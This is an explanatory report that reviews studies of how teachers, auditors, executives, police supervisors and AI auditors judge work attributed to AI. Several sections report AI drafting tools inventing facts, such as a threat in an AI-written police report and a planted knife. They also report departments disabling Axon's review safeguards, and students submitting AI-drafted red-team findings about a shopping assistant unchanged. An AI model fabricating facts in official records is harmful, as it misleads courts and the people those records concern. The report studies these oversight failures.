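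An experiment on anger would also have to count false objections. Suppose a calm reviewer objects to 50% of the errors in a report and 5% of the sound passages, while an angry reviewer objects to 60% of the errors and 20% of the sound passages. The angry reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling errors from sound passages (sensitivity, d′, is 1.09, compared with 1.64 for the calm reviewer). If a study counted only the errors caught, anger would falsely appear to improve judgement.

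An AI author may also make errors easier to correct. Telling a colleague that their work is wrong can embarrass both people, especially if the colleague is senior or the reviewer will soon need a favour from them. Correcting an AI avoids this embarrassment. Neither experiment showed this advantage. The teachers corrected a colleague's harsh marks more than an AI's, and the managers' reviews were on average about equally good under every label. But the colleague in both experiments was fictional, so nobody risked an awkward conversation. The advantage could be larger in a real office.

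Even if outrage does improve checking, the AI label's effect through outrage would probably be small. Suppose the label lowers outrage by 0.42 standard deviations, as in the main study by Bigman and colleagues. Suppose also that each standard deviation of outrage raises the number of errors caught by 0.2 standard deviations, which is only a guess:

effect of the label through outrage = 0.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations

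An experiment would need about 4,400 reviewers, split between two labels, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The managers' experiment had 813 people across three labels and was probably too small to detect it. A firm would also have trouble noticing such an effect among its own staff.

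## Financial auditors and executives weighing AI evidence

Many figures in company accounts are estimates. A bank estimates how much of its lending will never be repaid, and an insurer estimates the cost of claims it has not yet paid. Managers often prefer an optimistic number, so the audit firm may ask a specialist for a separate estimate. If the specialist's figure is less favorable than the client's, the auditor decides how large an adjustment to propose. Researchers use the size of this adjustment to measure how much weight the auditor gave the specialist.

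An auditor who gives less weight to an AI specialist's estimate gives more to the client's figure. In the main audit experiments, the AI's estimate is sounder than the client's, so discounting it leaves a misleading figure uncorrected. The Greek teachers and the managers, by contrast, were checking supposedly AI-generated work that contained errors.

### A $28 million disagreement over bad loans

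In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when evidence against the client came from their firm's AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist. This is an example of algorithm aversion. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

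The participants were 170 senior staff from the Big Four accounting firms, averaging about four years' experience. They took charge of the audit of a fictional bank whose allowance for bad loans looked too small, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. The dispute was over the value of the property securing the loans. The appraisals were out of date and prices had risen, so both sides raised the values, but the bank raised them more. The audit firm had consulted three indices of commercial property prices, but the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. The bank told the auditors it preferred not to make an adjustment.

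Some auditors read that the audit firm's loan grades came from its in-house valuation group, and others that they came from an AI called the Amadeus System. The case described the two sources as equally accurate and reliable. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values, but kept its final figures the same. In the more structured version, the bank applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way. In the less structured version, its loan officers and credit analysts used their judgement, drawing on recent sales, local trends or conversations with estate agents.

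| Bank's method | Average adjustment, human specialist ($m) | Average adjustment, AI system ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| More structured | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Less structured | 22.13 | 19.94 |

Dividing these amounts by the disputed $28 million approximates weight on advice, with the bank's figure as the starting point. When the bank's method was structured, auditors gave the human specialist's evidence a weight of 0.71 and the AI's 0.40. On average, those with the AI's evidence left $16.8 million of the disputed amount uncorrected. When the bank's method was less structured, the weights were 0.79 and 0.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

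The structured method was just as open to manipulation here, despite looking more trustworthy, because the bank had chosen which indices to use and that choice affected the value of every property. Applying the indices consistently would not remove any bias in them, but would spread it evenly across the valuations.

The auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when the bank's method was structured, whether their own firm's evidence came from an AI or a human specialist. Higher ratings went with smaller adjustments among auditors who had the AI's evidence, but made no significant difference among those who had a human specialist's. The AI label therefore seems to have made auditors more willing to let the bank's evidence outweigh their own firm's, without changing their opinion of that evidence. They didn't regard the AI as illegitimate either. When asked whether their firm considered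 the source credible, they gave the AI an average of 5.61 out of 7 and the human specialists 5.92, which was not a significant difference.

The $8.6 million gap under the structured method is strong evidence, since chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand experiments. Whether the structure of the client's method makes the difference is less certain. The researchers dropped 29 of the 199 usable responses because those auditors misidentified which version of the case they had read. Among the remaining 170, the effect of the AI label differed between the two methods, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. (The paper reports 2% because it counts only differences in the predicted direction.) With all 199 included, the figure rises to about a third. Inattentive participants make an effect harder to detect, but dropping people after they have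 read the materials can make the groups less comparable.

The earlier version of the paper concludes that auditors discounted the AI only when the client's method was structured. The published abstract instead says "particularly", which fits the evidence better. Only 4% of the auditors had worked with AI on an audit, so the experiment may mostly show how auditors treat an unfamiliar tool. Later experiments suggest the discount depends on what auditors know about the system and how they feel about their own skills.

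### What auditors know about the system

If auditors discount an AI because they can't see how it reached its estimate, a fuller explanation should help. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested this with 98 audit managers who had about seven years' experience. The fictional client, an insurer, had set aside $560 million for claims, while the specialist estimated $588 million. Most of the gap came from different forecasts of how much people would travel after the pandemic. The client expected travel to stay 16% below its pre-pandemic level, while the specialist expected it to stay only 10% below, which would mean more car accidents and more claims.

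Some managers received a brief memo that outlined the specialist's method and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

| Specialist's memo | Average adjustment, human specialist ($m) | Average adjustment, AI system ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 19.20 | 12.76 |
| Detailed | 15.74 | 16.66 |

Managers given the brief memo discounted the AI much as the earlier auditors had. The AI's evidence and the human specialist's were treated almost alike by managers given the detailed memo, who on average gave the AI's more weight and the specialist's less than managers with the brief memo did.

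Commerford and Holman explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. It holds that people who have little opportunity to think a claim through rely on simple cues, such as whether it comes from an expert, while people with more information judge the claim itself. On this account, a manager who reads a brief memo trusts the human specialist because of the specialist's expertise, and a more detailed memo gives the manager something to criticise. Earlier research that Commerford and Holman cite found that auditors often skim specialists' memos for the conclusion and accept it at face value, which supports the first part of this explanation. The larger adjustments for a human specialist may therefore reflect deference to an expert rather than closer reading.

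The evidence that detail helps is weaker than the table suggests. Neither the $3.9 million rise for the AI nor the $3.5 million fall for the human specialist was statistically significant at the usual level. The paper's main statistical test compares only the two groups that read the brief memo, so it supports the finding that managers discount a briefly explained AI but can't show that a longer explanation removes the discount. In a further check, the remaining averages were close to the theory's predictions, but with about 25 managers in each group, this is modest support.

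How much people rely on an AI may depend on how a firm describes it, as well as on how fully its report explains an estimate. Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025) describes two experiments by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, who both worked on the bank experiment. One involved experienced auditors, and the other involved people with business degrees standing in for company managers. All participants considered the value of a patent with help from an algorithm. Some read that the algorithm learned from new information, and others read that it was static. Participants relied more on the algorithm described as learning, but this preference was much weaker when the patent's value was less uncertain.

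The preference for an algorithm that keeps changing is a little surprising in a profession that values documentation, because such an algorithm is harder to inspect. It may also be reasonable, since a system that updates itself is more likely to cope with new conditions. Both groups were judging an algorithm, so the experiments don't show whether auditors would have given either version as much weight as a person. They do show that auditors respond to a description of the system's abilities, and a firm could write a flattering description of a poor system.

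### Auditors who feel their skills are out of date

An auditor's reaction to AI evidence may depend more on the auditor's own standing in the firm than on the evidence. Audit firms now urge their staff to learn data analytics and AI, and experienced auditors who built their careers on accounting knowledge may conclude that their firm no longer values it. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What’s Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, argue that some of these auditors protect their self-esteem by criticizing advice that relies on AI.

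The researchers ran two experiments, published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. According to Moone (2026), in *Study*, they recruited highly experienced auditors from major firms in the Netherlands and had them complete the task in person with pen and paper, to avoid distractions. The auditors first ranked their professional skills, tending to put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. In the first experiment, some then wrote about their strongest skill and others about their weakest. As far as they knew, the writing exercise was unrelated to the audit case that followed.

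In the case, the client had chosen an aggressive discount rate, the rate used to convert future income into a value today. A lower rate makes an asset look more valuable. For example, $10 million due in ten years is worth about $4.6 million today at a rate of 8%, and about $3.9 million at 10%. A valuation specialist told every auditor that the client's rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion stayed the same, and only how much the specialist had relied on AI varied.

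Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave the advice less weight when the specialist had relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as lower in quality. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the advice for the specialist's reliance on AI. Psychologists call writing about a strength in this way self-affirmation, and it had this effect even though the skill usually had nothing to do with AI.

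The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had affirmed their skills gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. Moone reports the researchers' suggestion that many auditors already feel threatened at work and so give such advice less weight, and that affirmation removes this effect. That is plausible, but the result doesn't prove it, because writing about one's strengths might also make people more open to advice in general.

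Unlike the bank experiment, this one attached the AI label to a person's advice. That is probably the more common situation in an office, where a colleague signs the memo and an AI did much of the analysis. The lower ratings of the specialist's competence suggest that staff who are open about using AI may lose some respect, at least from colleagues who feel insecure about their own skills. Staff would then have a reason not to disclose it, and reviewers would know less about how the reports they check were written.

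Peecher and colleagues recommend that firms combine AI training with recognition of traditional audit skills. Moone reports that they also suggest calling the training "skill building", because "upskilling" implies that staff lack something. In the experiments, participants did a writing exercise immediately before a single case, so the results are no reason to expect that renaming a training course would have the same effect, or that one exercise would still help months later.

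### Executives who receive the auditor's finding

The client's executives also review the auditor's findings, because they decide how much of a proposed correction to accept. They usually have a reason to resist, since many corrections lower the company's reported profit or assets. An executive who dislikes a correction could cite an AI's involvement as a reason to dismiss it.

Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie tested how 115 financial executives weigh AI evidence. Of these executives, 62% were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes the experiment. The executives had to decide the value of a fictional company's patent after its auditor had proposed a lower figure. They read that the company had used either human specialists or an AI system to produce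 its own valuation, and that the auditor had also used one or the other.

When the company used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it also came from an AI rather than a person, a difference of $1,045,391. When the company relied on human specialists, executives rated the auditor's AI valuation almost as reasonable as the human one. The groups averaged fewer than 30 executives, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

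Goizueta Business School's *#Expert Research* explains that the researchers randomly assigned the company's use of AI in the story the executives read. This makes the result better evidence of cause and effect than the organisational-chart finding, which compared managers from firms that really did differ. Although the Wisconsin article describes executives at "AI-using companies" as trusting AI more, the result concerns an imaginary employer and provides little evidence about companies that have used AI for years.

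Estep's explanation is that a company's use of AI signals that using it is acceptable. Executives who read that their company used AI also judged the auditor's AI valuation more accurate. A company's use of AI doesn't make an auditor's estimate more accurate, so these executives seem to have accepted the finding because the method was familiar. The managers at firms with AI on the organisational chart may have done something similar when they caught fewer errors in an "AI employee's" drafts. Familiarity did no harm in the patent case, because it made executives more willing to accept a correction against their interests, but it is a risk when the draft contains mistakes.

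The researchers also surveyed executives. In Georgia Tech's *The Use of AI By Financial Executives and Their Auditors* (2024), MacKenzie says the executives were "rightfully cautious" about AI but not averse to it. They hoped it would make audits faster and cheaper, and wanted people to remain responsible for the decisions.

An executive's reaction can also depend on whether the finding is a surprise. Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, asked 100 financial executives from listed US companies to act as the finance chief of a fictional energy company. The auditor always proposed reducing the value of the company's patents by $8 million, based on evidence from either an AI system or the audit firm's valuation specialists. Earlier discussions had led some executives to expect a reduction of $7 million to $9 million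 and others to expect $3 million to $5 million.

Before the negotiation, executives stated the adjustment they would offer first, the one they hoped to reach, and the largest they would accept. The table gives the averages in millions of dollars.

| | Expected, human | Expected, AI | Unexpected, human | Unexpected, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 3.30 | 4.95 | 4.34 | 3.68 |
| Goal | 4.50 | 6.06 | 5.19 | 4.53 |
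| Limit | 5.85 | 6.71 | 6.02 | 5.20 |

Executives who had expected the adjustment conceded more to the AI than to the human specialists on all three measures, while those who were surprised by it conceded less to the AI. The first result is well supported. In the second, only the difference in limits would be significant in the usual two-sided test, and only barely. The evidence that surprise changes the effect of the AI label is therefore stronger than the evidence that executives penalise an AI for surprising them.

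Executives who were surprised by a human specialist's adjustment offered about $1 million more than those who had expected it. If surprise makes people resist, they should have offered less. The experiment also produced only a small difference in surprise, which averaged 6.86 out of 10 among executives who had expected a smaller adjustment and 5.80 among those who had expected one of about the right size.

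Godewatta and colleagues attribute the larger concessions to pleasant feelings about the AI when its finding matched expectations, and the smaller ones to doubts about its credibility when it did not. If this explanation is right, executives accept an AI's finding most readily when it matches what they already thought. An unexpected finding is more likely to contain something they have overlooked. Executives may be right to demand more evidence for it, but that would also justify demanding more evidence for a human specialist's unexpected finding.

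### Warning signs in an inherited analysis

An auditor can decide how much to move towards a figure without further investigation, but scrutinising the figure often requires it. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that measured whether auditors asked for further investigation. Experienced auditors in the Netherlands judged whether a company's reported sales were reasonable. They all saw the same five charts, four of which fitted the reported growth in sales. The fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of employees and the floor area of the company's premises. A company that sells more with far fewer staff and less space may have become more efficient, or it may have invented the sales.

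One group of auditors worked on developing the analysis themselves before they saw the finished charts. A second group learned that a colleague had developed it. A third group learned this too, and also received a memo on how the colleague had developed it.

AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports results for 173 auditors. Of those who had helped develop the analysis, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. The warning sign was equally visible to both groups.

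Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, and their mediation analysis supports this explanation. People develop this feeling by controlling something, knowing it well or putting effort into it, and they then feel more responsible for what happens to it. But the auditors who worked on the data analysis had also chosen and checked the data, so they may have had more reason to believe that the fall in staff numbers was real and not a recording error. Auditors who only received the charts could more easily assume that the unusual one was a mistake.

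The memo described the work that had gone into the analysis, such as the hours spent testing whether the data were reliable. Among auditors who received it, 34% followed up the warning sign. NC State (2025) quotes Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers, who calls this "substantially better" than the result without a memo and advises firms to write down how they develop such tests. The advice is sensible because memos take little effort to write, but the remedy is weaker than Brazel suggests. It closed 8 points of a 28-point gap, and about two-thirds of the auditors who received the memo still did not follow up. Li and colleagues conclude that the memo made auditors more sceptical, but with 173 auditors divided among several groups, an 8-point difference between two groups could also be due to chance.

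This experiment involved no AI, since colleagues had supposedly made the charts, but it is relevant because anyone who reviews an AI's report also inherits the analysis behind it. If ownership matters, moving staff from preparing audit files to reviewing them could make them less likely to pursue the anomalies they see. There is some reason to doubt this, since the managers who checked budgets and job descriptions did no better on average when they were told the drafts were their own. But the managers had only been told this, while the auditors had actually done some of the work.

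Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose a more direct test, in which some auditors would do a task on loan losses themselves and others would have a generative AI do it. The researchers would then measure the auditors' motivation and, in a second experiment, the quality of their judgement on a later task. They predict that both will be worse when the AI does the first task, but they have no results yet.

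### Rejecting a finding without checking it

A general distrust of AI doesn't help auditors tell good findings from bad ones. Rejecting a finding takes no more effort than accepting it, so an auditor who gives an AI's finding little weight may look careful without having reviewed it carefully.

Suppose an AI system produces 100 audit findings, of which 80 are sound and 20 are wrong. One reviewer distrusts AI and rejects 40% of the findings without checking them. On average, this removes 32 sound findings and 8 wrong ones. Of the 60 that remain, 12 are wrong, so the error rate is still 20%. A second reviewer checks every finding and rejects 12 wrong ones and 8 sound ones. Of the 80 that remain, 8 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 10%. The second reviewer did a much better job, but a firm that judged reviewers by how often they overruled the AI would prefer the first, who rejected twice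 as many findings.

The size of a proposed adjustment has the same weakness as the rejection rate. In the bank case, the auditors could see by comparing two reports that the bank had left out the least favourable price index. An auditor who noticed this had good reason to propose a large correction, whoever had prepared the firm's estimate, but another auditor could have proposed the same correction only because they trusted the specialist.

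It can be reasonable for auditors to discount AI evidence they cannot check. Auditors often lack the expertise to evaluate a complex estimate, so they consult a specialist and must judge the answer mainly by how reliable the source usually is. The auditors in the bank experiment read that the AI and the human specialists were equally reliable, but they might sensibly have doubted a firm's praise for its own new system.

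Experience can also justify doubt about a tool. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that auditors were less sceptical about warning signs from data analytics when the tool raised more false alarms. But even after ten false alarms, the eleventh warning could be real. A low opinion of the tool is a reason to check the most important warnings, but it can't show which of them are false.

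In an audit, discounting the AI is also the comfortable choice. The client in the bank case had already said it didn't want an adjustment, so auditors who discounted the AI's evidence avoided an argument with the people who pay for the audit. Peecher and colleagues report that the auditors in their study became less sceptical of the client's aggressive estimate when they discounted the specialist's advice.

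For both the Greek teachers and these auditors, the AI label went with a smaller correction to a wrong figure that was already in place. The teachers deferred to an AI's harsh mark and corrected it less, while the auditors resisted an AI's estimate and corrected the client's balance less. An AI label may affect how willing people are to change an existing figure, as well as how much they trust the AI. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

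The experiments with specialists also did not test cases in which auditors would be right to discount the specialist's evidence. Commerford, Peecher and their colleagues always gave auditors sound evidence against a doubtful client figure, so auditors did better when they gave the specialist more weight. A self-affirmation exercise or a longer memo that makes auditors more receptive to good AI evidence might also make them more receptive to bad evidence. The danger would be greatest if the AI wrongly agreed with the client, because the auditor would see two matching figures and have no disagreement to investigate.

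## Police supervisors who did not know which reports used AI

Police supervisors often approve reports without knowing who or what wrote them, unlike the teachers, managers and auditors in the experiments above, who were all told who or what had supposedly produced the work they were judging. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an AI-written draft that said a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the body-camera footage, the woman said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the tool on a past case. A supervisor who read only the report would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

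### The officer and the supervisor

The tool was Draft One, made by Axon, the leading supplier of police body cameras. Hundreds of US police departments use it. According to Axon's user guide, the camera's audio uploads when the officer stops recording, and the officer can request a draft five minutes later. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and its severity. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model from OpenAI then writes the narrative from those details and a transcript of the audio. The tool does not process the video, according to EFF (2025), a digital rights group. It leaves bracketed placeholders where the officer can add observations.

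The officer reviews the draft first and has to sign a statement that it is consistent with their own recollection. A supervisor, often a sergeant, then approves the report or sends it back. The supervisor was usually not at the incident, so they have to trust the report or watch the footage.

Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, by the same team, reports that errors in such a report can distort people's memory, and that actively reviewing it only partly protects against this. An officer whose memory has shifted towards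 the draft could sign a false statement believing it to be true.

A transcript also leaves out anything not said aloud. On RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn gives the example of a person who sweats and looks around nervously while answering questions. Criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, argues on the same podcast that no language model can write a complete police report, because the report has to record the officer's perceptions.

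### What the supervisors thought of the reports

Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 92 supervisors from departments across the United States to judge 80 real police reports without knowing which ones used AI. The supervisors were sergeants or more senior officers and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. They produced 354 evaluations, about four per supervisor and four or five per report. According to a summary by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, officers wrote 20 of the reports with Draft One and 60 without it.

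The reports came from a randomised trial, probably the one that Adams and colleagues ran in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They randomly chose which of 85 officers would use Draft One and found that it saved no time. Axon ran a blind comparison of 80 Draft One narratives and 200 written by officers alone, and reported similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity. But Axon took the narratives from ordinary police work, where the two groups of officers and cases may have differed from the start.

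In the study by Adams and colleagues, AI assistance made no reliable difference to the overall quality score, but supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038). Adams describes this as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, or about 0.36 standard deviations. Supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, close to earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt in real departments.

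The accuracy result is less secure than its p-value of 0.038 suggests. Supervisors rated how accurate each report seemed, rather than counting its errors against the footage. Accuracy was also one of six ratings. If AI assistance had no effect on any of them and the ratings were independent, at least one would still have a p-value that low about 21% of the time.

Adams and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence, which is that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six ratings. A sign test asks how often this would happen by chance. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all six would be negative is ½ multiplied by itself six times, or 1/64. All six could equally have been positive, so the test doubles this:

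p = 2 × 1/64 ≈ 0.031

This calculation assumes the six ratings are independent, but a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down for clarity, completeness and usefulness together. If the six ratings contained only as much information as three independent ones, the p-value would be 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. If they all measured a single general impression, they would always agree, and their agreement would be no evidence. The ACLU's summary also names only five ratings, and five out of five would give a p-value of 0.0625 even if they were independent.

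Another evaluation shows how little a sign test can settle. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a blind comparison in which the developers of a drafting system had experts judge 113 pairs of reports written with and without it. The assisted reports scored higher on all six measures, so the same test would again give a p-value of 0.031, this time in favour of AI. Only the differences in terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75) were individually significant. Both measures concern the writing more than the facts, so AI could improve a report in these ways and still make it less accurate.

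### Whether supervisors could tell which reports used AI

The supervisors also guessed which reports had used AI, and Adams and colleagues measured their success with the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as a reviewer becomes more willing to say "AI". The area under it is the chance that the reviewer finds a randomly chosen AI-assisted report more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half.

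Suppose a supervisor gives two AI-assisted reports suspicion scores of 60 and 30, and three ordinary reports scores of 50, 40 and 20. Matching each AI-assisted report with each ordinary one makes six pairs. The AI-assisted report has the higher score in four of them, so the AUC is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. A perfect reviewer would score 1, and one who guessed at random would average 0.50.

The supervisors' AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. AUC is a fairer measure than the share of correct guesses, because a supervisor who called every report human-written would have been right about 60 of the 80 but would still have an AUC of 0.50. The 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.57 if all 354 evaluations were independent, but it must be wider because several supervisors judged the same reports. The supervisors may have had a slight ability to spot AI, but a department couldn't rely on it.

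### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Adams and colleagues are mainly concerned that supervisors approved the AI-assisted reports at the same rate as the others, despite rating them less complete. Lower completeness is almost inevitable when a tool works only from a transcript. They consider the supervisors' failure to detect AI less serious, since nobody asks supervisors to do that.

A supervisor may notice a fault in a report and still approve it. For example, a sergeant may mark a report down for completeness because it doesn't describe the suspect's behaviour, but approve it because the department's standard doesn't require that description. The sergeant might decide differently if the department required supervisors to return reports that lack the officer's own observations. An article in the trade publication Police1 describes a sergeant who returns a grammatically correct report because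 it lacks the detail a court would need, and calls this the new standard of review.

The supervisors may not have failed in this way. Accuracy is the only rating for which Adams and colleagues report a significant difference, so the evidence that supervisors noticed the missing information is weak. The equal approval rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because the study could easily have missed a difference even if supervisors had acted on every doubt about accuracy. Suppose they had based approval entirely on perceived accuracy and approved the top 22% of ordinary reports. A fall of 0.36 standard deviations in perceived accuracy would have reduced approval of the AI-assisted reports by 9 points, to about 13%. If the supervisors' work was evenly spread, only about 88 of the evaluations concerned AI-assisted reports, which gives a margin of error of at least 10 points either way.

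The averages also don't show which reports the supervisors approved. They rejected more than three-quarters of the AI-assisted reports, which may have included the incomplete ones. To show that supervisors noticed a gap and ignored it, researchers would have to compare each supervisor's completeness rating for a report with their decision on it.

Readability is a different case, because supervisors' ratings didn't reflect it at all. The AI-assisted reports were measurably harder to read, and the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports the same of AI-generated witness statements in Britain. One of the measures Adams and colleagues used was Flesch Reading Ease, on which higher scores mean easier text:

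score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A report that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch reading ease score of about 65, while one that averages 20 words and 1.7 syllables scores about 43. Supervisors' ratings didn't correlate with these scores or with a second measure based, like Scrabble points, on how rare a text's letters are.

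Adams and colleagues consider this a failure because prosecutors, defendants and jurors also have to understand the report, and they recommend retraining supervisors on what quality means for those readers. But the Flesch formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so a short, vague sentence scores better than a long, precise one. A supervisor who ignores the score may be concentrating on the facts. Adams says on the RTI podcast that officers get into trouble under cross-examination over wrong or missing facts, and that he has not yet seen this happen over a misspelled word. By that standard, the missing observations are the more serious problem.

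### What the study can't show about labelled reports

Hiding the source worked unusually well, because the supervisors' guesses about which reports used AI were unrelated to which ones actually did. So their opinions of AI can't easily explain why they rated one group of reports as less accurate.

The conditions were also fairly realistic. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) reports that police in Lafayette, Indiana, turned off the notice that Draft One adds to reports by default, and then couldn't list the cases in which they had used Draft One. Supervisors there may well have approved AI-assisted reports without knowing it, but laws such as California's now require disclosure.

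The study can't show what supervisors would do if they knew a report used AI. A notice might lead them to check the facts against the footage, or to trust the software with the details. It might also make no difference, as was true on average for the managers who checked budgets and job descriptions.

Limited evidence suggests that knowing about the tool improves supervisors' opinion of the reports. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed officers and supervisors after a randomised trial in a single department, apparently the one in Manchester. The supervisors perceived noticeable improvements in quality and completeness, whereas those in the blind study saw no overall improvement. Supervisors in Manchester received a list of the officers in the training, so they could tell which officers had the tool.

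This comparison is rough because the Manchester patrol division had only 14 sergeants and three lieutenants, and the survey asked for general impressions, not ratings of particular reports. Such impressions can be wrong. In the same survey, 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time, although the trial found no saving. A direct test would give supervisors the same 80 reports, some labelled as AI-assisted and some not, along with the footage, and researchers would count the errors they caught.

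### Errors that Axon plants in drafts

Axon has tried to make officers read the drafts before supervisors see them. Noah Spitzer-Williams, an Axon product manager, told Police Magazine that the tool should have enough "friction points" to stop officers from rushing through them. One optional setting requires a minimum amount of editing. Another puts obvious errors in the draft for the officer to remove. The ACLU (2024) gives the example of a silly sentence about a flying squirrel, and reports that Axon's chief executive has conceded that agencies' feedback on this setting was not great.

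Few departments seem to want the features that force officers to review drafts. Mother Jones obtained records from seven departments, and six had turned these features off. The seventh, in South Jordan, Utah, required a minimum number of changes but let officers bypass the requirement. The count covers all review features, so it doesn't show how many departments had tried the planted errors, and departments that answered a records request may not be typical. EFF also reports a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

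No published study shows whether the planted errors make officers check more carefully. Unlike the seeded errors described earlier, these are meant to be easy to find. Deleting a flying squirrel shows that an officer looked at that sentence, but not that they compared the rest of the draft with what happened. Finding the squirrel might even persuade them that they had finished checking.

Errors that look plausible are much harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers tried to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were not on duty, so they might do better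 at work. But they knew they were supposed to correct the reports, which should have made them more careful than usual.

According to the article, Axon's planted errors probably don't resemble those an AI is likely to make. It suggests planting realistic ones and monitoring whether officers correct them. EFF says Draft One's original draft disappears when the officer closes the window, so departments would struggle to monitor corrections. Axon may know more, because its *FAQ* (2025) describes an analysis comparing drafts with the reports officers submit, which could at least show how much officers change.

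If an officer and a supervisor both missed a made-up knife in a report on a live case, the error could affect whether a prosecutor brings charges. Departments could avoid that risk by planting errors in draft reports from closed cases instead and asking officers to check the drafts against the footage.

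## Auditors of AI systems who submit AI-drafted findings

Like a police officer who uses Draft One, a person who audits an AI system can take part in the events being reported, have software draft the account, and submit it as their own. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied 71 people who tested an AI shopping assistant. These auditors submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The study did not measure whether the drafts were accurate, so it can't show how many of those reports the auditors had checked.

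### How AI helps with an audit

In this kind of audit, a person sends an AI system requests that might make it behave badly, reads its replies and reports any failures. Park and colleagues gave the auditor of an AI shopping assistant three AI agents to help. A scenario generator suggests tests, which the auditor can use, edit or ignore. When the auditor ends the conversation, a detector reads the transcript and reports whether the shopping assistant failed. The detector also gives the type of failure (such as an unsafe recommendation or an invented product specification), where it happened and how serious it was. A report generator then drafts a report of three or four sentences. The auditor can change the draft, the type, the severity and the verdict before submitting the report.

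The auditor makes the final decision, but the draft does not independently confirm the flag. The report generator receives the detector's verdict and explanation, so a mistaken flag is likely to produce a draft that repeats the mistake. The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may also share blind spots.

The auditors were students in one course at a US university, and most had never done this kind of testing. Each worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the agents first. The students were told to find as many failures as they could.

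### What the auditors did with the flags and drafts

With AI help, the auditors ran 310 tests, and the detector flagged a failure in 275 of them. The auditors recorded the same type of failure as the detector in 264 of the 275 (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). The median report was 16 words long without AI help and 52 words long with it. The researchers had instructed the report generator to write three or four sentences, so the added length is not evidence of more thought.

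Auditors were more selective about the suggested tests, and 21 of the 71 used none of them. The reason may be effort more than trust, since an auditor has to pick a suggested test for it to be used, whereas a draft goes into the record unless someone changes it.

Some participants said they thought less with AI help. One felt closer to the reports they had written alone, and said of working with the AI that they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Others described the agents as "thinking for me". These comments fit the earlier finding that financial auditors were less likely to follow up a warning sign in an analysis they had inherited. Participants disagreed about the detector. One said it had caught safety failures they would have missed, while others complained that it flagged harmless conversations. So at least some auditors were judging the flags, even though the records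 they submitted rarely differed from the detector's flags.

Auditors rated 43% of their tests as high or critical in severity with AI help, compared with 14% without it. They may have found worse failures or copied higher ratings from the detector. All three agents were available at once, so the study can't separate these effects.

### What an unedited draft can show

An auditor may leave a draft unedited because they checked it and found no mistakes, or because they never read it. Checking these drafts would have been quick, since a 52-word draft takes about 15 seconds to read and the shopping assistant's replies were only three to five sentences long. But the auditors were trying to find as many failures as possible, and they averaged less than three minutes per test, including the time to choose it.

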